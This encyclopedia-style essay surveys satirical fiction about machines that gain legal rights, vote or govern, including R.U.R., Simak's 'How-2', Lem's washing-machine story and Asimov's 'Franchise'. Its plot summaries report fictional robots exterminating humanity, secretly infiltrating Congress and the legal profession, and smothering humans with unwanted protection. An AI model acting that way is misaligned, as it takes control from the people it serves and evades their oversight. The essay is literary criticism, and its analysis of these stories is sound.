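# Satirical fiction about AI systems that vote and hold political office

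## What the stories imagine and the ideas they rely on

In *A Voter's Guide to the 2050 Election*, a comic piece that the humor site McSweeney's published in October 2022, robots have taken over the United States. They have kept the rule of one person, one vote, but added one vote for every Nest thermostat, Fitbit, chatbot, drone and pacemaker.

The piece belongs to a small tradition of satirical fiction in which machines acquire legal rights, vote, run for office or govern, and people have to decide how to respond. Satire here means writing that mocks real people or institutions, often by following an absurd rule to its logical end. The tradition predates the computer, as Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) describes a country that destroyed its machines for fear that they would one day rule. The machines range from household appliances to artificial people of flesh and blood, but the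 writers mostly use them to examine human arrangements, such as who belongs to a political community and who gets to decide that. Many of the stories also show human disempowerment, in which people lose their real influence over the decisions that govern them, by force, by law or by their own consent.

### Persons, citizens, voters and officeholders

"Robot rights" sounds like one thing, and the stories often treat it as one. It covers at least four.

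Legal personhood is the status of being able to hold rights and duties in law. A company has this status although it is not human. It can own a building, sign a lease and sue its landlord, but as a rule it cannot vote in public elections. Citizenship is membership of a political community. A child can have it from birth, along with a passport and a claim to the state's protection, but typically cannot vote until 18. The franchise, meaning the right to vote in public elections, is therefore distinct from both personhood and citizenship. Eligibility for public office is distinct from the franchise, since an American can vote for a member of the House of Representatives at 18 but cannot become one until 25.

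Legal personhood, citizenship, the vote and public office can be granted separately and in different orders. A court could make a robot a legal person so that it could own its tools, without giving it the right to vote. A president could appoint a machine as a minister even if it was neither a legal person nor a citizen. Each step needs its own argument, and the comedy in the stories often comes from nobody giving one.

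Karel Čapek's *R.U.R.*, the play that introduced the word "robot", also jumps from equal treatment to voting. In the play, published in 1920 and staged in 1921, a young woman named Helena Glory visits a robot factory and tells its managers that robots should be treated the same as people. "So you mean they should have the vote!" replies Hallemeier, the head of robot psychology, who then asks whether they should also be paid a wage. She says of course they should, and the conversation turns to what a robot would buy. In the 1923 English version, *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, by Paul Selver and Nigel Playfair, Hallemeier supposes that the robots are to vote, drink beer and order the managers about, and Helena defends only their drinking beer. Nobody in the scene returns to the vote in either version.

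### Satire by reductio

To prove a claim false by *reductio ad absurdum*, a logician assumes it is true and reasons step by step to a contradiction. A satirist similarly accepts one odd rule and applies it more strictly than any real official would, but stops when the result is ridiculous or horrible and leaves the reader to work out what went wrong. Often the problem is an ordinary rule that the writer kept alongside the odd one and that the reader has always lived with.

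The satire about voting thermostats relies on the fact that "one person, one vote" leaves open who counts as a person, so whoever holds power can decide. The robots in the McSweeney's piece decide in their own favor, as property-owning men once did.

Čapek develops a longer reductio in his opening scene. Domin, the factory's general manager, asks Helena what sort of worker is best. She guesses an honest and dedicated one, but he says it is the cheapest, the one with the fewest needs. Young Rossum, the engineer who turned his uncle's laboratory experiments into a business, designed a worker by that rule. A man feels happy, plays the violin and likes to go for a walk, none of which helps him weave or calculate, so Rossum left it all out. Any factory owner who compared wage bills in 1920 was already using the same rule. Čapek removes the limit that human bodies had set on it, and the cheapest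 worker eventually makes both the other workers and the customers unnecessary.

One weakness of the method is that the writer chooses which consequences follow, so a reductio can expose a flaw in a rule without predicting anything. Its target can also be unclear. A reader who finds machine rights silly will take the thermostats as a joke about machine rights, while another will see a joke about the people who have always written the voting rules. The target can even shift within one work. Hallemeier's line about the vote is a joke at Helena's expense, but it no longer seems to be once a robot stabs him in the second act, set ten years later.

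### *R.U.R.*: the word, the League and the revolt

The title stands for Rossum's Universal Robots, the name of the company. "Robot" comes from the Czech *robota*, the forced labor that serfs owed their lords. Čapek's brother Josef, a painter, suggested the word. *The Brothers Čapek* (2022), in the online journal *Blackbird*, quotes Karel's 1933 newspaper account of rushing in with the idea for a play and finding Josef at his easel, mumbling his replies because he had a brush in his mouth.

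These first robots are made of flesh. The factory mixes it like dough, spins their nerves in a mill and assembles the parts, and the finished robots can pass for people. Helena mistakes the typist, a robot, for a woman. Then she mistakes the managers for robots, calls them brothers and offers them the help of the League of Humanity, the campaign that sent her. (In the 1923 version it is the Humanity League, and its membership has grown from two thousand to two hundred thousand.) The managers are amused and rather kind. Domin explains that agitators and missionaries arrive on every ship, and that the company lets them all preach to the robots, who remember every word but don't care about any of it. When Helena says that the League wants robots to be treated properly, the technical director agrees at once, because he dislikes seeing machines damaged, and asks her to enroll everybody in the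 room. The managers stop agreeing with her only when she says that the League wants to set the robots free.

The League wins nothing, and Helena marries Domin. Over the next ten years the robots' position changes for reasons that have little to do with her campaign. Workers rise up and smash robots, the robots receive weapons to defend themselves, and governments turn them into soldiers. A newspaper reports that robot troops have massacred more than 700,000 people on a commander's orders and that a week has passed without a human birth. It also carries a small item about a robots' union in Le Havre. Soon a leaflet calls on the robots of the world to exterminate mankind, preserve the factories and railways, and return to work.

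With the house under siege, Domin asks his colleagues whether they should trade the secret of robot manufacture for their lives. This is the closest the play comes to an election. Three of the men say yes, and Alquist, the builder, leaves it to the will of God. Helena, who burned both copies of the formula that morning, asks whether Domin wants her answer too, and he tells her that the responsibility is too great for a girl like her.

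The robots kill everyone except Alquist, whom they spare because he works with his hands as they do. They set up a Central Committee and a government and fill their storerooms with goods for a next generation they cannot produce. When Alquist asks why they destroyed humanity, a robot leader named Damon refers him to the history books and says that to be like people, one has to dominate and kill. At the end Alquist finds two robots who have fallen in love and sends them out as a new Adam and Eve.

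Many critics took Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* for a new *Frankenstein* or an attack on capitalism. That disappointed Čapek, who had meant it partly as comedy and thought the ending was hopeful. Jordan's *The Czech Play That Gave Us the Word 'Robot'* quotes him telling a London paper after the premiere that the product of the human brain had escaped the control of human hands, and that this was "the comedy of science."

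### Voters made to order

If we take Hallemeier's joke literally, votes for machines would differ from every earlier extension of the franchise. When legislatures gave the vote to working men, women and eighteen-year-olds, those people already existed, and no candidate could have more of them made. They had wants of their own, and nobody owned them. Americans who had been slaves were freed before they could vote.

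Robots differ on every count, and the figures in Čapek's play show how much the first one matters. The factory makes fifteen thousand robots a day and sells them for $120 each, clothes included. Early in the opening scene, Domin dictates a letter confirming an order of fifteen thousand for a firm in Hamburg. If each robot had a vote, the firm would be buying fifteen thousand votes for $1.8 million. In a year the factory could add nearly five and a half million voters. This assumes that each machine counts as one voter, which is far from obvious once machines can copy themselves or share a network.

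The robots are also property. When Helena begins to say that her village "employed" a robot as a road sweeper, Domin corrects her: "Robots are bought and sold." An owner who disliked the way his robots voted could send them to the scrap heap, where the company sends any that stand still and grind their teeth. A secret ballot would protect a robot much less than it protects a tenant, because a landlord cannot see how his tenant voted, but an owner can open up his robot and look.

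The manufacturer also decides what the robots are like. Dr. Gall, the head of research, works on nerves for pain, since robots that feel none keep injuring themselves and that costs money. Later he secretly alters the temperament of a few hundred robots because Helena begs him to. After hearing of the Le Havre union, Domin wants a factory in every country to make "national robots" with different colors and languages. People would train each factory's robots to hate all the others, so that robots never unite again. The plan is also a reductio of the nationalism that had just led Europe into a world war. If such robots could vote, a company that chose whom they hated could also decide an election before anyone had campaigned.

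Robot voters resemble earlier voters more than they first appear to. Opponents of women's suffrage used to say that wives would vote as their husbands told them, and opponents of votes for the poor said much the same about servants and their masters. Parents shape their children's politics as well. A satirist can use these similarities to make the case against robot voters sound like an old excuse. But a husband could only put pressure on a wife who already had a mind of her own, and a parent raises only a few children. A robot manufacturer designs its robots' minds and can make fifteen thousand a day to the same pattern.

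Čapek's characters disagree about whether the robots' design or their number caused the disaster. Gall blames the alterations he made to some of them. Busman, the commercial director, calculates that Gall altered only about one robot in a million and blames the number sold. He says the company filled every order, and once the robots were stronger than people, the rest was bound to happen. The plot summary printed with the 1923 version supports Gall's explanation, on the ground that a few hundred altered robots were enough to supply the ringleaders. Both men may be right, since Radius, who leads the assault on the house, is one of Gall's robots but needs the crowd behind him.

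### The Three Laws of Robotics

One answer to *R.U.R.* is to design the revolt out. The American writer Isaac Asimov thought it a terribly bad play that had earned immortality with a single word, and he gave his own robots a safeguard against its ending. He set it out in a 1942 story, "Runaround," as the Three Laws of Robotics. In plain words:

1. A robot may not injure a human being, or stand by and let one come to harm.
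2. A robot must obey human orders, unless obeying would break the First Law.
3. A robot must protect itself, unless doing so would break the First or Second Law.

The ranking matters as much as the wording. A robot must refuse an order to kill a person because obedience comes second, and since self-protection comes last, it must obey an order to walk into a furnace if no human would be harmed.

Asimov wrote his Three Laws of Robotics as engineering rules, but they have odd effects in politics. Under the Second Law, a robot would have to vote as it was told, so whoever gave the order would control its vote. Under the Third, it could hardly vote in its own interest. But the First Law forbids a robot to stand by while people come to harm. If people are about to elect someone who will harm them, a robot that takes this law literally has to intervene, even if they order it to stop. Jack Williamson's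 story "With Folded Hands" (1947) takes that kind of protection to its limit, and people lose control of their lives without any robot uprising. The robots keep them from risky sports, then from driving their own cars, and eventually from eating unhealthy food.

Later satirists could count on readers to know the Laws, and much of their comedy depends on what the wording leaves open, such as what counts as harm. Scholars know the Laws too. For *The History of AI Rights Research*, Harris (2022) searched 270 academic publications on whether artificial beings deserve moral consideration for keywords. Asimov's name appeared in 71 of them and *R.U.R.* in 19. The searches only matched words, so the counts show how familiar the two names are, not what each scholar thought of them. Harris also cites the critic Seo-Young Chu, who observed in 2010 that the idea of robot rights is as old as the word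 "robot."

### Three questions for every story

The stories differ a good deal in length, period and seriousness, but two questions make them easier to compare. The first is which machines become persons, citizens, voters or officials, and how much each one's vote is worth. The second is who gains power. Whoever builds, owns or instructs the machines may gain more from the machines' new rights than the machines do.

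The humans in these stories may fight, sue, laugh, go along with the machines' rule, or vote to give up their own say in government. Some stories then have a reversal, in which people take political power back from the machines, or the machines give it up or lose it in a vote. *R.U.R.* has no reversal, and Alquist is the only human left by the time the robots begin to die out.

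## Robots become persons in court: Simak's "How-2" and Lem's washing machines

The robots in Clifford D. Simak's "How-2" gain their freedom in a lawsuit over a shipping error. The American magazine *Galaxy* published the story in November 1954, and Asimov, Greenberg and Waugh reprinted it in *Robots* (1989). The hero, Gordon Knight, is a clerk who works fifteen hours a week and fills the rest of his time with do-it-yourself kits. He has built his own house and added eight rooms to it. A colleague fills his own teeth, and a magazine advertises a kit for taking out your own tonsils. Knight orders a mechanical dog for $250, but the manufacturer, How-2 Kits, sends him a robot by mistake. He tells himself he will assemble it, take it apart and send it back.

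The robot, Albert, turns out to be an experimental model that can build other robots. How-2 Kits had packed him away because robots sell for $10,000 each, and a dozen Alberts would have flooded the market within a year or two. He makes his first sons from scrap metal, gives them all names beginning with A and sets them to landscaping Knight's hundred acres.

A local tax assessor soon counts 38 robots on the lawn, values them at $5,000 each and adds $190,000 to Knight's taxable property. The Internal Revenue Bureau counts 52, treats their full retail price of $520,000 as a capital gain, taxes half of it and demands about $130,000 from Knight, who earns $10,000 a year. Albert will not let Knight sell any of the robot family. Instead, he prints two bales of counterfeit money, which Knight makes him burn. Then How-2 Kits sues for the return of Albert and every robot he has made.

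Knight's neighbor Anson Lee, a lawyer who owns a large law library but would rather lie in his hammock, takes the case and thinks it nearly hopeless. Albert cannot testify because a robot has no standing in court, so Albert builds three dozen robots that know only law. In *Lawyers in Science Fiction* (1991), the novelist Robert J. Sawyer later called most legal practice "database work", meaning finding precedents and summarizing them, and these robots do it very well. Lee does all the talking in court, while the robots scribble citations for him and cover the floor around his table with paper.

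### From stolen goods to people

How-2 Kits first tries to get the robots out of the courtroom. Its lawyers say the company may own the robots, so Lee is making it contribute to a case against itself. Lee answers that the court has yet to decide whether the company owns them. The judge finds no rule against robot assistants, since nobody had ever imagined them, and lets the robots stay.

The company then explains that Knight ordered a dog, received a robot and dishonestly kept it. Lee agrees with all of this, and the judge asks whether he is pleading guilty. But Lee's defense rests on what Albert is, and over six weeks he builds it up as follows:

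1. Albert can reason, and he has free will, because he can adjust a task to events that nobody foresaw.
2. He reproduces, and he loves his children.
3. He is therefore the counterpart of a human being in everything except metabolism.
4. A being of that kind cannot be property.
5. Nobody can steal what is not property, so Knight did not steal Albert but liberated him.

The company replies that Albert makes robots only because its engineers built him to, and that robots have no spiritual sense. Lee answers that atheists are still human. When the company says that robots have no emotions, he points to Albert's love for his sons. He adds that robots lack hatred and greed, and lectures the court at length on humanity's history of both. The Treasury asks the court to declare robots property, because governments would otherwise lose the tax on them.

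The judge finds for Knight and goes further than the case requires. He reasons that if robots are not property, "they must be people," with all the rights and duties of the human race. He says the ruling outrages his conscience and that he hopes a higher court will reverse it.

Outside the story, that last inference would be the first to fail, because ownership and personhood are separate questions. The moon is not a person even though nobody owns it, and a company is a legal person owned by its shareholders. American courts before the Civil War treated slaves as property and also tried them for crimes. Simak's plot depends on a judge who thinks that answering one question settles the other.

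Lee's conclusion also has a gap. Knight decided to keep the robot when it was a crate of parts, and parts are property, even if Albert became a person when Knight switched him on. Lee could reply that the factory had already switched Albert on once, so the crate held a dismantled person. That would make the company's conduct much worse than Knight's. But Lee would have to persuade the court that a dismantled person is still a person, which he never tries to do.

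The evidence for free will is also weak, since a chess program, too, adjusts to moves that nobody foresaw. Real judges have been more skeptical than fictional ones. Robohub's *What the past of robotics law says about its future* describes a 1987 Maryland case about whether the mechanical puppets that sing and dance in Chuck E. Cheese restaurants gave a "performance" for tax purposes. The court explained at length why a robot could not show the necessary spontaneity. The law professor Ryan Calo and his team combed through thousands of American cases that mention robots. Stanford CIS, a research center on internet law, quotes his conclusion that judges take a robot to be "something without discretion."

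Lee also accuses the company of breaking monopoly law by hiding Albert from the public. American courts have generally let the owner of an invention leave it unused, and even a proven violation would not have freed Albert. The enormous tax bill is also unrealistic, because American income tax generally waits until the owner sells something, and Knight has sold nothing. The ruling on the assistants is the most plausible, since a lawyer can consult a machine if no rule forbids it.

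### What the verdict costs Knight

The verdict clears Knight of theft and frees him from the taxes. It also prevents a war, since Albert has ringed the lawn with rocket launchers and sworn to fight to the death if the company wins. Knight walks out into a garden as beautiful as he had dreamed but takes little pleasure in it. He curls his fingers as if around a tool and wonders whether anyone will let him go back to his model trains.

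In the basement, Albert hugs him and promises that he will never have to do anything again. A sign for the new law firm is ready, with Lee's first name beside those of three robots. Albert wants an injunction to stop humans from wasting metal, glass and the energy that robots live on. He also plans to take over How-2 Kits and sell its kits already assembled, to save customers the trouble.

The customers had been paying for the effort itself. Lee explains early on that people have more leisure than they know how to use, so they buy ways to fill it and call the result thrift. Simak's main target is a consumer economy that relieves people of work and then sells it back to them in boxes. Albert takes the customers at their word and ruins this arrangement by doing what the product was supposed to do.

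Black Gate's review *Galaxy Science Fiction, November 1954* (2021) describes the story as enjoyable, light-hearted and humorous. Tangent Online's *X Minus One*, which introduces the 1956 radio version, compares its robots to the smothering protectors of "With Folded Hands." The last page supports the darker reading, because Knight whispers "Great" in response to Albert's plans and agrees that he will not have to worry about a thing for the rest of his life.

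Before the verdict, a newscaster reports that politicians are already wondering how to win the robot vote. Frederik Pohl took up that subject in "Servant of the People," but Simak doesn't pursue it. His robots may not need the vote. They can win much of what they want in court, with lawyers who remember every precedent, and Albert has built six daughters who can build more robots.

### A new law for every loophole

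Simak's judge changes the status of robots with one ruling, while the legislators in Stanisław Lem's "The Washing Machine Tragedy" make a series of small fixes, each leading to another. The bibliographic entry *V* on the site Author Wars dates the Polish original to 1963 and the English translation to 1981. The narrator is Ijon Tichy, a space traveler whose adventures belong to what the SF Encyclopedia's *Lem, Stanisław* calls the "black grotesque" side of Lem's work. The spelling of names varies between translations. In the Hungarian one, *Mosógéptragédia*, the rival manufacturers are Nuddlegg and Snodgrass.

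Nuddlegg releases a washing machine that also irons, mends and embroiders improving mottoes on the towels. Snodgrass responds with one that composes verses to suit the customer's level of culture. Later machines chat, do the children's homework and analyze dreams. A model that promises to turn its owner into an Einstein sells badly, so Snodgrass spends $350,000 on the rights to build machines in the shape of film stars, and sales jump by 87 percent. Their other equipment leaves room for barely a dozen handkerchiefs. Some of these machines fall in with gangsters, and Congress intervenes.

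The first law is the Mac Flacon Act. Every amendment adds its sponsors' names to the title, which eventually has thirteen.

| Names in the title | What Congress decides | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An owner is not liable for crimes that an intelligent appliance commits without his knowledge and consent. | Owners secretly agree on crimes with their machines and then plead ignorance. |
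| 2 | Appliances get limited legal personhood, mainly in criminal law. Courts can sentence them to as much as 250 years of forced washing. | Humperlson takes his accused machine apart, and the court faces a heap of wire and coils. |
| 3 | Nobody may alter an electronic brain that is facing trial. | Hindendrupl's machine, a marriage swindler, takes itself apart when the police catch it. It forgets the crime and goes unpunished. |
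| 5 | A brain that dismantles itself to escape the law goes for scrap. | Accomplices buy the scrap and rebuild the machines. Then a court acquits Murderson's machine as insane, and it shoots an assistant prosecutor. No asylum takes machines. |
| 7 | Insane machines go to special institutions. | Sane machines use their constitutional rights, form associations and campaign for equality. |
| 13 | Machines may not own land, hold copyright in the arts or own themselves. Their offspring belong to the parents' owners. | Rich machines trade through sham companies and rent the legal personhood of human beings. Artistic ones pay less gifted writers to sign their books. |

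The story's one machine in public office, Senator Guggenshyne, also appears in the episode about the rebuilt criminals. He defeats an amendment against resurrection that a committee had approved, and soon afterward it comes out that he is a washing machine. From then on, every member of Congress is tapped with an iron hammer before each session.

Some of these loopholes would fail in a real court. Humperlson would face a charge of destroying evidence, forgetting a crime is not normally a defense, and an acquittal for earlier offenses would not cover a new shooting. Lem has to leave out much of ordinary criminal law so that his Congress must keep passing new laws. The first and last evasions are more plausible. An owner who plans a burglary with his washing machine has "knowledge and consent," but a prosecutor would have to prove it, as with any two accomplices. People likewise already lend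 their names to companies that somebody else controls.

In the second law, Congress makes the machines legal persons so that it can punish them. A washing machine can now serve the sentence for a robbery that its owner arranged, while the owner goes free. The last law keeps the machines liable for crimes but no longer lets them own themselves, which brings back a kind of slavery. American slave codes, too, gave a mother's children to her owner.

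None of the laws Tichy reports limits what Nuddlegg and Snodgrass may build. When demand for insane machines rises after the Murderson case, companies make deliberately faulty ones for sadists and masochists. Nuddlegg gains a reputation as a progressive employer by giving washing machines 30 percent of the places on his supervisory board, with the right to speak at shareholders' meetings but no vote. The manufacturers worry only when the machines begin to reproduce, and they secretly agree to restrict the supply of spare parts. The machines respond by asking Congress to enforce the antitrust laws. Lee makes a similar complaint in "How-2," where the company hides Albert to protect its prices.

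### One man or three hundred thousand robots

The hardest case in Lem's story begins with a human, the self-taught philosopher Katody Mattrass, who believes that God made humanity as scaffolding for electronic brains. To free robots from human rule, he takes advice from eminent lawyers, flies to the Crab Nebula and turns himself into robots. A police patrol finds a human figure 520 miles long that seems to be doing the breaststroke. It breaks up into pieces the size of ordinary people, which gather into a small planet. When the commander asks what he is, Mattrass says that he is not a robot, because he comes from a human, and not a human, because he has rebuilt himself as a robot.

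The State Department wants to stop Mattrass before he sets a precedent, but it has to decide what to charge him with. It argues that he killed himself by turning into robots, and that the robots that continue him were his property and pass to the Treasury because he left no heirs. His lawyer replies that if Mattrass continues, he must exist, and so cannot have committed suicide. The lawyer adds that the robots are Mattrass himself, not an inheritance, and that a court cannot impound parts of a man's body. When the department objects that lifeless parts cannot add up to a living person, the lawyer produces a statement from Harvard physicists that everyone is made of lifeless atoms.

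The department now calls the robots Mattrass's "products." The lawyer calls them Mattrass's children and names the electrical engineer Melania Fortinbrass as their mother. When the department insists that conceiving a child differs from programming a robot, he asks it to specify the proper way to conceive a child. It publishes an illustrated answer, the Pink Book, whose main author is an 89-year-old professor of obstetrics. The lawyer objects that the professor has probably forgotten the decisive details. When the department turns to the Bible, he replies that God made Eve from a single body part and that no sane person considers her a robot.

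The point about atoms refutes the department's general rule, because living things consist of lifeless parts, but it does not show that these robots make up a living man. The argument from "continue" depends on the word's double meaning, since a bakery can continue for years after the baker has died. But the lawyer only has to refute each definition the department offers, and the department makes this easy by choosing definitions to get the result it wants.

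Lem mocks legal formalism, the habit of deciding cases from the wording of rules without asking what the rules are for. Simak's judge has the same habit, but he fears that he is following the letter of the law against its spirit. Lem's lawyers have no such doubts. The national bar holds a special meeting on Mattrass, where Tichy hears about twenty speakers argue variously that he exists, that he does not, that he has founded a state and that he belongs on a scrap heap. One argues that he is a single person in about 300,000 copies, which would complicate an election. A judge reasons that because the robots are neither Mattrass nor human, they are nobody and the nebula is empty.

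Then people shout that there are electronic brains in the hall disguised as lawyers. The chairman goes around with a compass, and the ushers throw out anyone who attracts the needle. They nearly throw out Tichy too, until he gets rid of his pocketknife and can opener. After an X-ray inspection, only he and the chairman remain. Tichy takes the compass, and the needle swings toward the chairman. He taps the chairman's belly and hears it ring. Tichy throws him out, looks at the hundreds of abandoned briefcases and hats, and goes home.

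Nobody ever rules on Mattrass. The machines had argued every side of the question, as tediously as people would have, although the protesters said they were bound to be biased. They had taken over almost the whole legal profession without anyone noticing. Once the machines are gone, Tichy is alone in the hall.

### Human for tax purposes

Both stories were written before anyone could seriously plan to manufacture an employee. In a much later short story, posted online by its author, a carmaker does this routinely. It switches on a new mind called Autumn, and a supervisor named Miriam explains that Autumn is legally human and will be offered a job on the assembly line. Autumn asks why a factory needs a conscious being for work that a machine could do.

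The reason is an automation tax, a percentage of the value of all work done by machines. Governments introduced it when automation began to put people out of work, because they taxed workers' income but let the owners of machines keep everything the machines earned. The rate kept rising, partly because machines could not vote or protest. Meanwhile an international agreement gave artificial humans the same legal status as biological ones, and some of Autumn's predecessors persuaded a court that they should therefore pay tax as humans do, so their work is exempt from the automation tax.

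If a machine does work worth $100, costs $10 to run and faces an automation tax of 60 percent, its owner keeps $30. If an artificial human does the same work at the same running cost for a wage of $40, the owner keeps $50. With these figures, the owner keeps more by employing an artificial person whenever the wage is lower than the tax, so each tax increase strengthens the company's incentive to make them. Biological workers are also exempt, but they are slow, and the factory has to build levers and buttons for them.

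How-2 Kits fights personhood because it would lose its stock, while the carmaker welcomes it because ownership has become expensive. Simak's and Lem's manufacturers are ridiculous, but the carmaker behaves impeccably. Miriam is kind, and the law requires that Autumn be free to refuse the job and to leave it. Yet Miriam knows how different ways of breaking the news affect "conversion rates," and Autumn, who is a few minutes old and has no body, has little bargaining power. The story satirizes how the company uses everyone's good intentions to serve its own interests.

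The tax argument holds only because of the international agreement. Personhood alone would not be enough, since companies are legal persons and pay different taxes from human beings. Even with equal status for workers, a legislature could tax any employer that manufactures its own staff, because the tax would apply to the company's conduct and not affect the workers' rights. The company would fight the tax, and the artificial workers might well join in, since it would make them more expensive to employ. Unlike the machines they replaced, they could protest, and they could vote against the tax if equal status includes the right to vote.

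## Elections decided by a computer: Asimov's "Franchise" and related stories

Isaac Asimov's "Franchise," published in the magazine *If* in August 1955, is set in a 2008 in which almost every American has lost the vote. A giant computer called Multivac picks one citizen, questions him for three hours and uses his answers to work out the winner of every election in the country, from the presidency down to a council seat in Wilkesboro, North Carolina. The candidates are still human, and Multivac cannot vote, holds no office and has no legal rights.

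### The Voter of the Year

Norman Muller is a clerk in a small department store in Bloomington, Indiana. In October, pundits begin guessing which state the voter will come from, and four of them say Indiana. Norman's wife, Sarah, works out his chances. Of 200 million Americans, only people between twenty and sixty are eligible, "and it's always men," so the odds are about fifty million to one, or one and a quarter million to one if the voter comes from Indiana. Sarah follows the contest more eagerly than anyone else in the family, but none of them remarks that she is ineligible because she is a woman.

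Linda's grandfather, Matthew, remembers real voting. He complains that Multivac was supposed to end partisan politics and wasteful campaigns, but politicians now campaign more than ever, without knowing where the single voter lives. He tells Linda, who is ten, that everybody voted until about forty years ago. People grew impatient with counts that lasted all night, so they built machines that could forecast the result from the first few votes. The machines got bigger and needed fewer votes, until Multivac needed only one. Linda has trouble with the idea that people once chose for themselves, and asks whether Multivac told them whom to vote for.

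Then a secret service agent named Phil Handley comes to the door and tells Norman that he will represent the American electorate. Norman has to stay indoors until Election Day, without newspapers or television, in case they influence him. On the morning of November 4 an armored car takes him through empty streets to a hospital, where technicians attach instruments that record his blood pressure, heartbeat, sweat and brain waves. Multivac is in a secret place underground and sends its questions by beam. The technicians want to know how strongly Norman feels, not whether he is lying, and the chief technician assures him that Multivac will understand his feelings better than he does. Afterward the only question Norman can remember is what he thought of the price of eggs.

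Norman asks who won, but the technician cannot tell him. Norman also has to sign a promise never to reveal the questions or his answers. But by then he has begun to feel proud.

### UNIVAC on election night

In the introduction to *Robot Dreams*, a collection that reprints the story, Asimov wrote that he foresaw best when he had "a good strong hint." For "Franchise" the hint was almost certainly the 1952 presidential election, which also fell on November 4. CBS television had borrowed UNIVAC, a computer made by Remington Rand, to forecast the contest between Dwight Eisenhower and Adlai Stevenson. The last polls had suggested a close race. With just over three million votes counted, UNIVAC calculated the odds of an Eisenhower victory at 100 to 1, according to the radio station KCUR (2012). The printout read "00 to 1," the Computer History Museum explains, because the programmers had never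 expected to need three digits. UNIVAC predicted 438 electoral votes for Eisenhower and 93 for Stevenson. The final result, Vice reports, was 442 to 89.

Viewers did not see that forecast when UNIVAC made it. *Battle of the Brains* (Chinoy, 2010) reconstructs the broadcast from recordings. The first forecast to air, at about 10:30 p.m., gave Eisenhower a lead of 314 to 217. An hour later the forecast was nearly tied at 270 to 261, while everything else the reporters were hearing pointed to a landslide. Within about twenty minutes the odds were back at 100 to 1. After midnight Arthur Draper of Remington Rand explained that his team had seen the original landslide forecast, "just plain didn't believe it," and had the machine disregard some of its information about trends.

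The commentator Eric Sevareid said he was delighted that the machine had been wrong for a while, because otherwise he and his colleagues would soon be out of work. The anchor, Walter Cronkite, replied that every election night he began to wonder whether it might be nice if machines took over. Three years later, Asimov's "Franchise" described a country where a computer decides elections.

The episode became a legend in which the computer was right and the humans were too timid to trust it. Chinoy calls this a "cartoon-like version" in Maryland Today's *The Dawn of Election Night Computer Forecasting*, and points out that early returns already had Eisenhower clearly in the lead. He notes in his dissertation that the *Hartford Courant* had called Connecticut for Eisenhower nearly three hours before UNIVAC's first forecast went on air. Remington Rand's publicity campaign helped spread the legend,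 according to the Computer History Museum's *Election Night 1952* (2024). Most of Asimov's readers probably knew this version, and "Franchise" works best as an answer to it. The legend raises the question of why people should finish voting if a computer can already predict the result.

### From three counties to one man

According to IEEE-USA InSight, UNIVAC compared early returns with past results from the same places, then applied the difference to places that had not yet reported. In "Franchise," Matthew gives Linda almost the same explanation. For example, if a state had three counties with 100,000 voters each and only one had finished counting, that county's change from past results would be applied to the other two.

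| County | Party's share last time | Tonight's count | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 40% | 46% | 46% |
| Birch | 50% | not in yet | 56% |
| Cedar | 60% | not in yet | 66% |

The party has only 46 percent of the vote in Ash, but it has gained six points there. If it gains six points everywhere, it will have 168,000 of the 300,000 votes, or 56 percent. The forecast depends on Birch and Cedar moving as Ash did. If they have moved four points the other way, to 46 and 56 percent, the party ends up with 148,000 votes and loses. The forecaster can't tell whether this has happened until Birch reports.

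Pollsters who question people at random face a similar limit. In a close race their margin of error is about three points with 1,000 people and about ten with 100. With one person the only possible estimates are zero and 100 percent. If 55 percent of voters support a candidate, a single voter chosen at random will name the loser 45 percent of the time.

Handley says Multivac already weighs billions of known facts and lacks only one, how the human mind is reacting that year. It chooses Norman, as the most representative American, to supply that fact. Asimov never gives the calculation, but the question Norman is asked about egg prices suggests how it might work. Suppose Multivac knows how much annoyance over prices, on a scale of ten, will turn each group against the president. Families with children are 40 percent of the public and turn at three. Clerks are 35 percent and turn at five, and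 farmers, who sell the eggs, are 25 percent and turn at eight. If Multivac uses Norman's pulse and sweating to estimate the national annoyance at four, the president wins with 60 percent. If the estimate is six, he keeps only the farmers and loses.

One man could settle an election if everyone is as annoyed as he is. Norman cannot show whether that is true, because a single reading cannot measure how much people differ. Particle physicists have since borrowed the idea, using one perfectly typical set of made-up data, called an "Asimov data set", in place of thousands of simulated experiments. They can do this because they wrote the model that would have generated those experiments, but no one has written such a model of the American public.

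A forecast also needs something to check it against. In 1952 election officials went on counting, and the count showed that the near-tie forecast at 11:30 was wrong. In the story's 2008 nobody counts votes, so Multivac's forecast is the result and no later evidence can contradict it. Matthew has a different complaint, saying, "Maybe I want to vote cockeyed just for the pleasure of it." He sees his vote as something he does, and might do differently on the day, rather than a fact about him that Multivac can discover in advance.

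### Blame, money and pride

Norman is terrified of being blamed. People still curse the "MacComber vote," which put a bad president in office in 1988, although Humphrey MacComber was only a truck farmer who never asked Multivac to pick him. Norman used to curse him too. Nobody talks about the winner's wild promises or his racism. Sarah tells Norman that everyone knows Multivac is responsible, but the public cannot punish a computer and has evidently forgiven the politician, so all the blame falls on MacComber, who had the least say in the result.

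Sarah wants to use Norman's selection to get publicity, a branch manager's job for him and a decent pension plan. When he objects that this isn't the point of being Voter, she tells him it will be *his* point. Linda is thrilled until she finds she can't leave the house. Matthew growls and stays in his room. Handley, who has delivered the news five times before, says he has never seen the look of holy dedication that voters wear on television.

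The law professor Daniel Solove, on his blog TeachPrivacy, reads the story as a satire on blind faith in technology. He compares Multivac's secrecy with a 2016 Wisconsin case in which a court sentenced a man partly on a computer's risk score, and the man could not find out how it worked because the formula was a trade secret. The comparison is good, but the faith in "Franchise" is not quite blind. Norman asks twice whether Multivac could make a mistake, and Handley cheerfully admits that it could. In 1993 it selected a man who died of a stroke two hours before the agents were due to notify him. "Now we don't question Multivac, do we?" sounds more like etiquette than belief. The Forward's *How sci-fi visionary Isaac Asimov foresaw the madness of our forthcoming election* puts more weight on Asimov's impatience with the citizens who let all this happen. Matthew's history supports that reading,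 since nobody seized the vote and people just wanted to know the result sooner.

The story's cruelest joke is Norman's pride. In the waiting room after the questioning, he is proud that for one day he is all of America. He doesn't know who has won or which of his answers mattered, and nothing he remembers suggests that anyone asked him which candidate he preferred.

### Whose franchise?

In the last sentence of "Franchise," "the sovereign citizens" of the first and greatest Electronic Democracy have, through Norman, exercised once again "its free, untrammeled franchise." We would expect "their," but Christopher Sims, in *Of the People, for the People, by the Robots*, reads the slip as deliberate. He takes "its" as a sign that the franchise belongs to the machine, which reaches the decision on its own.

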